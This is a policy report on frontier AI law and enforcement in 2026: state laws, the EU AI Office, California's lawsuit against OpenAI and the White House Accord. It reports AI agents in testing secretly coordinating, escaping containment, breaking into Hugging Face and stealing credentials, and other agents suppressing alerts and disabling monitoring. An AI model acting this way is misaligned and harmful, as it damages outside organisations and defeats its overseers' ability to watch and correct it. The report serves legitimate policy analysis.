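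Lawyers and officials disagree about how far the AI Act applies to models that a company has not yet released. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If the official is right, the AI Office can act after such an escape but has much less authority over the precautions that might have prevented it.

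### Which incidents a company must report

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

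The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadlines. Both laws count the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

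A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a company's most capable model without triggering a report to either state, if nobody had yet been hurt. For security, this is probably the most serious gap in the two laws, because a theft is best reported before the thief uses the model. The July break-in at Hugging Face may also fall outside the definition, since no one is known to have been injured. It would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

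The European rules are broader. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself to an outside system.

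The public will see little of what companies report. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. California will publish anonymous, combined figures each year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. There are decent reasons for confidentiality, as an early report of a weakness could help an attacker, but outsiders will not be able to tell from the combined figures which company had the incidents.

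### Protection for employees who report problems

Legal protection for employees matters more here than in most industries because most warnings about poor security will have to come from them. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using a contract to prevent such a report. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to a journalist.

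Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made each report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter, withholding any report from a director accused in it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavy burden, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can also order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

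SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices poorly secured model weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

In Europe, the AI Act places reports of violations under the EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers a much wider range of workers. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office has also opened two confidential tools, one for whistleblowers and one for complaints from anyone. However, most staff of the leading developers work in the United States, where the directive will not stop an employer from firing them for reporting a violation.

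### A company becomes answerable for its own rules

Both state laws require a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, all of which used to be voluntary. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't. The attorney general can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about the framework, unless the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

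Requiring companies to publish a framework lets legislators regulate a technology they do not understand well enough to write detailed rules for. It also avoids writing into law a test that will be out of date in a year. Some enforcement is fairly easy, since a court only has to decide whether the company did what it said it would, not how much security is enough.

The company can also write weak rules. A promise of two-person approval for every access to the weights is easy to break, and the breach is easy to prove. A commitment to "appropriate" safeguards is hard to break, so the law gives companies that think mainly about legal risk a reason to be vague. Companies also have a reputational reason to be specific, because customers, employees and outside graders compare the frameworks.

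A company can also change its rules. Both states require it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This seems to let a company loosen a rule, launch a model under the looser version and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later, though a court might decide that the old published text binds the company until the new one appears. The justification does not have to persuade anyone, so SB 53 would not have stopped the leading developers from weakening their pledges to pause, provided they published the new wording.

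Companies may also limit what they publish by redacting passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Companies are most likely to redact the passages on protecting model weights.

New York has more tools than California for dealing with weak frameworks. It has set up an office called DIGIT, within its Department of Financial Services, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers fund the office through a levy and may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies their main owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without a filing is $1,000 a day. The filing requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the law does not provide for refusing a company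 on safety grounds.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review the frameworks. Reviewers may embarrass a company with a thin framework, but they will have no minimum standard to hold it to. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes, the RAISE Act's state senate sponsor, introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would require the office to set minimum standards by July 2028. A companion bill deals with outside verification that developers follow their frameworks.

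Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law closely follows those of California and New York, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

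California and New York had both considered requiring audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 required them from 2030, to give what a California Assembly analysis called a nascent industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the enacted text does not. The original RAISE Act also required audits, but the amendment removed the requirement. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework but can do little if the company promised too little in it. In Illinois, the company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor.

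### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can challenge a company's judgement of what is safe, which no American state official can do under these laws. Its powers over general-purpose models range from milder to more severe measures. They took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the companies' duties did.

It can start by demanding documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sets out, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the work. After that it can require changes. The official text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request:

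1. Steps to comply with the general duties of model providers, such as documentation.
2. Measures to reduce a risk, where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
3. Restricting the model's availability on the market, or withdrawing or recalling it.

Although this is called a "request", the Act allows fines for a company that fails to comply. Before making a request, the office may open a structured dialogue with the company.

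The European procedure is fairer than the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes the Act's recital on safeguards, which gives providers the procedural rights of EU product-safety law, including reasons for a decision and normally a chance to respond before it takes effect. Anthropic got neither in June. But the European procedure is slower, and speed was the best argument for the June letter.

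The powers fit release decisions better than security. A withdrawal takes a model off the European market, but the company can keep selling it elsewhere, and the weights stay where they are. The list also gives the office no simple way to order better protection for the weights. The duty to keep an advanced model secure is in Article 55 of the Act, while the first kind of measure refers only to Articles 53 and 54. An order to improve security therefore seems to require an evaluation first, although the Commission could fine a company for breaching Article 55 without taking that route.

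A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

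### The largest fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue

The maximum EU fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California and New York set fixed amounts. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest penalties for a single violation are as follows:

| Law | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
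| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, with DIGIT handling registration | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 10 minutes, then half an hour |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 10 minutes, then half an hour |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

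The European maximum is 1,500 times California's. New York's original bill had set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, but even those would have been small for such a company. An attorney general could allege many violations in one case, so a developer's exposure is higher than the table suggests, and a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than any fine. Still, a $1 million fine would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to delay a launch by a month. The EU's maximum is large enough to affect that decision, if the company believes that the Commission would impose it.

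### Enforcement up to December 2026

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months, although watchdog groups have filed complaints. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on general law. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January. New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, as reported in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

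The AI Office acted sooner, sending its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, but that must be too late, since Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the requests concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

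In October the Commission confirmed that it had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models had attacked other organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

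Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. So the office has used its mildest power several times, but has announced no fine, withdrawal or evaluation under the Act. It may not yet be ready to evaluate the largest models by itself, because in September it was still building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

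Politics may also be slowing it. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. The Commission would risk another such dispute if it opened formal proceedings against two of the leading American AI developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

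### Do disclosure laws change what companies do?

Supporters of these laws expect publication and legal liability to improve conduct. A manager who wants to skip a promised test now has to deal with the company's lawyers, and an employee who objects can point to a written rule. The duty to tell officials about internal use may also lead a company to examine risks it would otherwise ignore.

Europe provides some evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Act's duties already applied, and the power to fine would take effect within days. But both companies announced the incidents soon afterwards, so the law may have had more effect on who heard first than on whether the incidents were disclosed at all.

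Sceptics say the laws write down what companies were doing anyway. California's legislature came close to admitting this in the findings at the start of SB 53, where it wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry practice, and that the problem was inconsistent reporting. If the law was meant to make reporting consistent, it should be judged on that, and it probably helps, but it would be a mistake to expect it to raise security by itself.

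The events of 2026 so far support the sceptics. When OpenAI's agents broke out in July, SB 53 had been in force for half a year and the European duties for nearly a year. OpenAI had also signed the European code. One failure does not prove that the laws had no effect, since nobody knows how many others they prevented, but no developer is yet publicly known to have strengthened its security or delayed a release because of them.

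The laws also provide only weak means of checking what companies report. In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and call for the EU to build the means to verify claims about computing power and test results. The complaint applies even more to California, where the law gives officials no new power to inspect a company's systems or test its models. So far, the laws have mostly given governments better information. The AI Office is best placed to turn that information into changes, and its handling of the two planned cases will be better evidence of whether it does so than anything available today.

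### The federal challenge to state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, a power known as preemption, but it cannot override the EU's AI Act. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law already overrides the state law.

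Neither has removed these three laws. After the order, New York finished its law and Illinois passed one, and in November New York was telling developers to register by January 1. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to Capitol News Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework. That seems right for the largest developers, which are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a law that only cancels the state rules is less likely, but a federal standard could still replace them.

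California and New York can each accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports. California's law, SB 53, also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Several frontier developers sell to the federal government, so an agency could use the wording of a contract to set aside part of SB 53 for one company, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

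## California's attorneys use general law against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has twice used laws much older than SB 53 to influence how OpenAI handles safety. In 2025 he obtained conditions on the company's restructuring through his power to supervise charities. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

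### Why a supervisor of charities had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It later built a large business under the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 it proposed to end that control.

The beneficiaries of a charity can rarely defend its purpose in court, so state attorneys general do it for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because California law covers nonprofits from other states that hold assets or do business there.

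OpenAI did not need a licence from California Attorney General Rob Bonta or Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings to restructure, but they could complicate its plan or possibly halt it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI changed the plan. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would still control it. On October 27, 2025, Bonta agreed not to object, and Jennings announced her decision the next day.

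The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove directors.

### The committee that can halt a release

The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates, had opposed the original plan. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group says the most important concession requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, when they decide safety or security questions.

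Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even where the company's own thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On paper, the committee has more control over a release than SB 53 gives any California official.

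No state official appoints the committee's members. The memorandum names only the chair, Zico Kolter, who sits on the nonprofit's board and is not allowed to sit on the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety and security information its directors receive. The other members may serve on both boards. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board.

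In a September 2026 review of how OpenAI had kept its promises, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that Kolter was still the only such director. OpenAI had appointed two new directors in July, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A director in that position has to ignore OpenAI's revenue when judging a model's safety but consider it in most other decisions.

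OpenAI promised to keep Bonta informed in several ways:

- It gives 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a significant reduction of the nonprofit's voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- It gives advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and promptly provides the contract behind the committee's approval right.
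- Senior company staff are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of another nonprofit committee twice a year.

Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. But the California memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell Bonta before it releases a model or after it loses control of one. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to examine the transactions that require 21 days' notice. The attorney general therefore oversees the corporate structure and relies on the committee for oversight of the models.

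The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes over the memorandum. OpenAI accepted that court's jurisdiction and cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The memorandum sets no fines. A judge could fairly easily enforce a promise such as keeping Kolter off the company's board, but it would be much harder to enforce the rule that directors consider only the mission, because the state would have to prove what the directors had considered. Bonta also had most of his bargaining power before the restructuring was complete, when OpenAI still wanted his agreement.

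Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence to the contrary in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

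So the committee does affect release dates. Outsiders cannot judge those delays because OpenAI has not given details such as how long they lasted and what worried the committee. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records that other testimony from the trial led more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations to ask Bonta to revisit the agreement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

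In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, and kept each agent in a closed test environment. The models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had removed or left out some of the safeguards it applies to public models.

Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's technical report, press coverage and the findings of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the incident. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since May 12. A team noticed this that month but did not understand what it meant. On June 27 the company's responders traced suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, erasing the agents'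 message board, and resumed the tests three days later.

The agents soon found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days. They ran code on the company's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private collections of code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and realised this only after Hugging Face had reported the attack. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

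OpenAI later acknowledged that the automated monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. That is probably the most damaging detail, because OpenAI already had these monitors and had publicly described them as important.

### Eighty losses of control

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He told a conference that month that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, the same court that would hear a dispute over the restructuring.

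The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the figure that drew most attention. Bonta's office went further in its press statement, calling the Hugging Face incident "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

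International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed attacks. An agent can escape its test environment without attacking anyone. The state does describe some intrusions into outside systems besides Hugging Face, including software repositories, public information websites and an Australian government health portal. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

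The state says it cannot be more exact because OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents. Bonta's lawyers complain that the company answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The publicity could discourage future disclosure, because a company that counted its near misses and reported them to the state saw the total become a headline, while a less careful company would have had a smaller number to report.

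### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and California alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state compares OpenAI's assurances of strict controls and constant oversight with what its staff did in May, June and July.

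The claim about misleading statements looks like the stronger part of the case, since much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports. It also covers promises that SB 53 may not. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate, narrower framework to satisfy SB 53 and the European code. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework largely concerns models released to customers. OpenAI's older, more demanding framework also covers internal models. The Unfair Competition Law applies to anything a business tells the public, so OpenAI cannot avoid it by choosing which document to file.

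To prove its second claim, public nuisance, California must show that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical cases involve pollution or a blocked road. The state argues that careless testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this harm outweighs the social value of testing models unsafely.

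This claim is less certain. The known intrusions hit a limited number of organisations, so the court would have to treat the risk of future ones as a harm to the general public. OpenAI can also argue that tests of dangerous abilities are valuable, since regulators and outside experts keep asking for more of them. California answers that it objects only to running such tests without adequate containment or monitoring. Florida called ChatGPT a public nuisance in an earlier suit over harm to children and other users. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes that approach as unusual.

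Much of the argument will be about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The warnings in the weeks before it support the state's case. OpenAI's defence is helped by the fact that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw and that staff did not understand the early messages. No court has ruled on any of this.

### A fine worth four minutes of revenue

California seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. The state has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, so the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

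Some of the 80 incidents may not be violations. A court might also count misleading statements, or the customers who received them, instead of incidents. A million misled customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair practices and to surrender any profits from them, though the profit from a badly supervised test is hard to determine.

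Unless the court counts violations very broadly, the injunction matters far more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Under SB 53, the company chooses and describes such measures itself.

### How a judge could end up setting security practice

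If California wins, the judge can order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. The order could, for instance, prohibit OpenAI from running a hacking test unless its monitors are working, or require it to stop all related tests when an agent escapes. The two sides could also agree on terms and ask the judge to make them binding, which is how many such cases end. Either way, the court can hold OpenAI in contempt if it disobeys.

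Such an order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would have reason to follow it. Their lawyers would know what one California court considered adequate, and many of the leading companies are based in the state. A settlement could have the same effect, even if no judge had decided whether its terms were sensible.

The case could also reveal facts that no outside body has been able to obtain, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process might produce a fuller account of what happened. Much of that account could stay private if the parties settle before trial.

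However, judges are poorly placed to supervise the result, because few know how to contain an AI agent and they normally learn about a problem only when one of the parties brings it to them. A case like this one can also easily take years, whereas OpenAI went from the first unnoticed messages to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months.

An order would also be difficult to word. A judge can punish a company for disobeying an order only if its terms were clear enough for the company to know what they required. "Keep all agents disconnected from the internet" is clear, but it could become useless or harmful as testing methods change. "Use adequate containment" would last longer, but the parties would argue about what was adequate after every incident. The judge could instead forbid the outcome, an agent entering someone else's systems, and let OpenAI choose how to prevent it. Bonta took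 roughly that position in 2025 while pressing OpenAI to protect children who use ChatGPT. "We leave it to them for the how," he told The San Francisco Standard. However, the court would learn that OpenAI had violated such an order only after its agents had broken in somewhere.

A judge could deal with part of this by appointing an independent monitor with technical staff, access to OpenAI's test systems and a duty to report to the court. The monitor would do most of what a regulator does, but for one company, and the judge could update the order as testing methods changed. This seems the most practical form of injunction if California wins.

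### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the company's response since July extensive and transparent, and said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had also created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

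He has a point about other developers, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after staff mistakenly ran them without proper containment. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of these in scale, sophistication and effect, but a rule that applied only to OpenAI would leave much of the danger in place.

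The argument is weaker as a legal defence. If every major laboratory had recognised the problem, OpenAI could more easily have foreseen the attack. A rival's mistake also doesn't make OpenAI's assurances about monitoring more accurate. The improvements since July may help OpenAI more, because a judge has less reason to order a change the company has already made. California will probably answer by citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

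### Why the committee did not prevent it

The Safety and Security Committee had the authority to intervene. Its remit includes model development, which covers a hacking test, and the memorandum requires its approval for the company's actions on safety and security. But the approval right depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published, and the company has not explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security", so resuming a test after repairing a server may not have needed approval.

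The committee's power to halt a release was no help here because nobody was releasing anything. The break-in resulted from small decisions that employees made over several weeks, such as leaving a test running in June and restarting it in July. The committee could have stopped those tests only if someone had told it about the warning signs. Kolter receives the same information as the company's directors, but that does not help if the warnings never reach them. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of the warning signs before the attack.

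The committee also lacks staff to investigate the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired staff to give away money. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to use the company's personnel and resources for free, and if the two disagree about how much the nonprofit needs, its board decides. So the committee could probably get staff if the board wanted it to have them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A board that sees the nonprofit this way is unlikely to give the committee staff to inspect the company.

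After the attack, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the company's investigation. The events under investigation may include the committee's own failure to ask questions, and the nonprofit it belongs to is a defendant in the lawsuit.

Bonta could have sued to enforce the 2025 memorandum instead. He would have had to show that directors put profit before the mission, or that OpenAI had denied the committee its approval right, and most of the evidence for either is inside the company. With the claims he chose, he can argue from what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did. The 2025 conditions may still matter if he wins, because an order could give the committee a staff or require employees to report every escape to it. That would probably be more useful than a list of technical measures, because the committee can adapt to a new model without going back to court.

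### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Other officials are using similar powers. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an industry-wide investigation.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify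 in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC is relying on its long-standing power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which closely resembles California's first claim. Bonta's suit concerns one company, but the FTC can compare incidents and safeguards at several and could seek similar changes from all of them. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. So far, though, the FTC has only asked questions, and Myrow notes that its investigations can take years. California is further along because its complaint is before a judge who can order changes.

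## The White House Accord and the proposals to give it force

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised President Trump that outside auditors would check their safety controls. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX owns. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

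Trump had earlier dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland attributes his change of position partly to the coming elections and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. More than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who backed stricter rules. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Several proposals published between June and November 2026 would give similar checks legal backing. They differ mainly on whether anyone outside the company could stop a release.

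### Four layers of checks

The accord fills a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
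2. **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** that independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the words about hacking follow the testing incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

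None of the four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft. The accord treats cybersecurity as an area in which a model might be dangerous, but sets no cybersecurity standard for the company's own defences. A company could carry out the whole accord and still be unable to stop a capable state from copying its models.

The accord also lacks most of what an outsider would need to hold a company to it. National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to oversee compliance and does not require anyone to publish the audits. It does not specify what an auditor must test or who is qualified to do it. The board committee has to see that problems are fixed, but the accord sets no procedure for handling a serious problem the week before a launch and gives nobody the power to stop a release.

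A broken promise could still have legal consequences, because California and the FTC can both act against businesses that mislead the public. If a company announced that an independent auditor was checking its controls when none was, either could argue that the company had deceived its customers. It would be much harder to show that a poor audit broke such a general promise.

### Auditors by December 31, standards a month later

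The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs this task force. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who also heads the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists the resulting deadlines:

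| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the external auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies only "aim" to meet the last of these, according to the White House statement that CNA quotes. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work, for a company to correct what the auditor finds, or for anyone outside the company to see a report. The board committees may therefore first meet before any auditor has reported.

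The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired that early may be asked to help write the standards and would then be assessing its own work.

Trump announced the task force on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February. The task force can ask the companies about their progress, and its members hold real powers in their other jobs, but it does not supervise the companies, and the accord gives it no right to see an audit.

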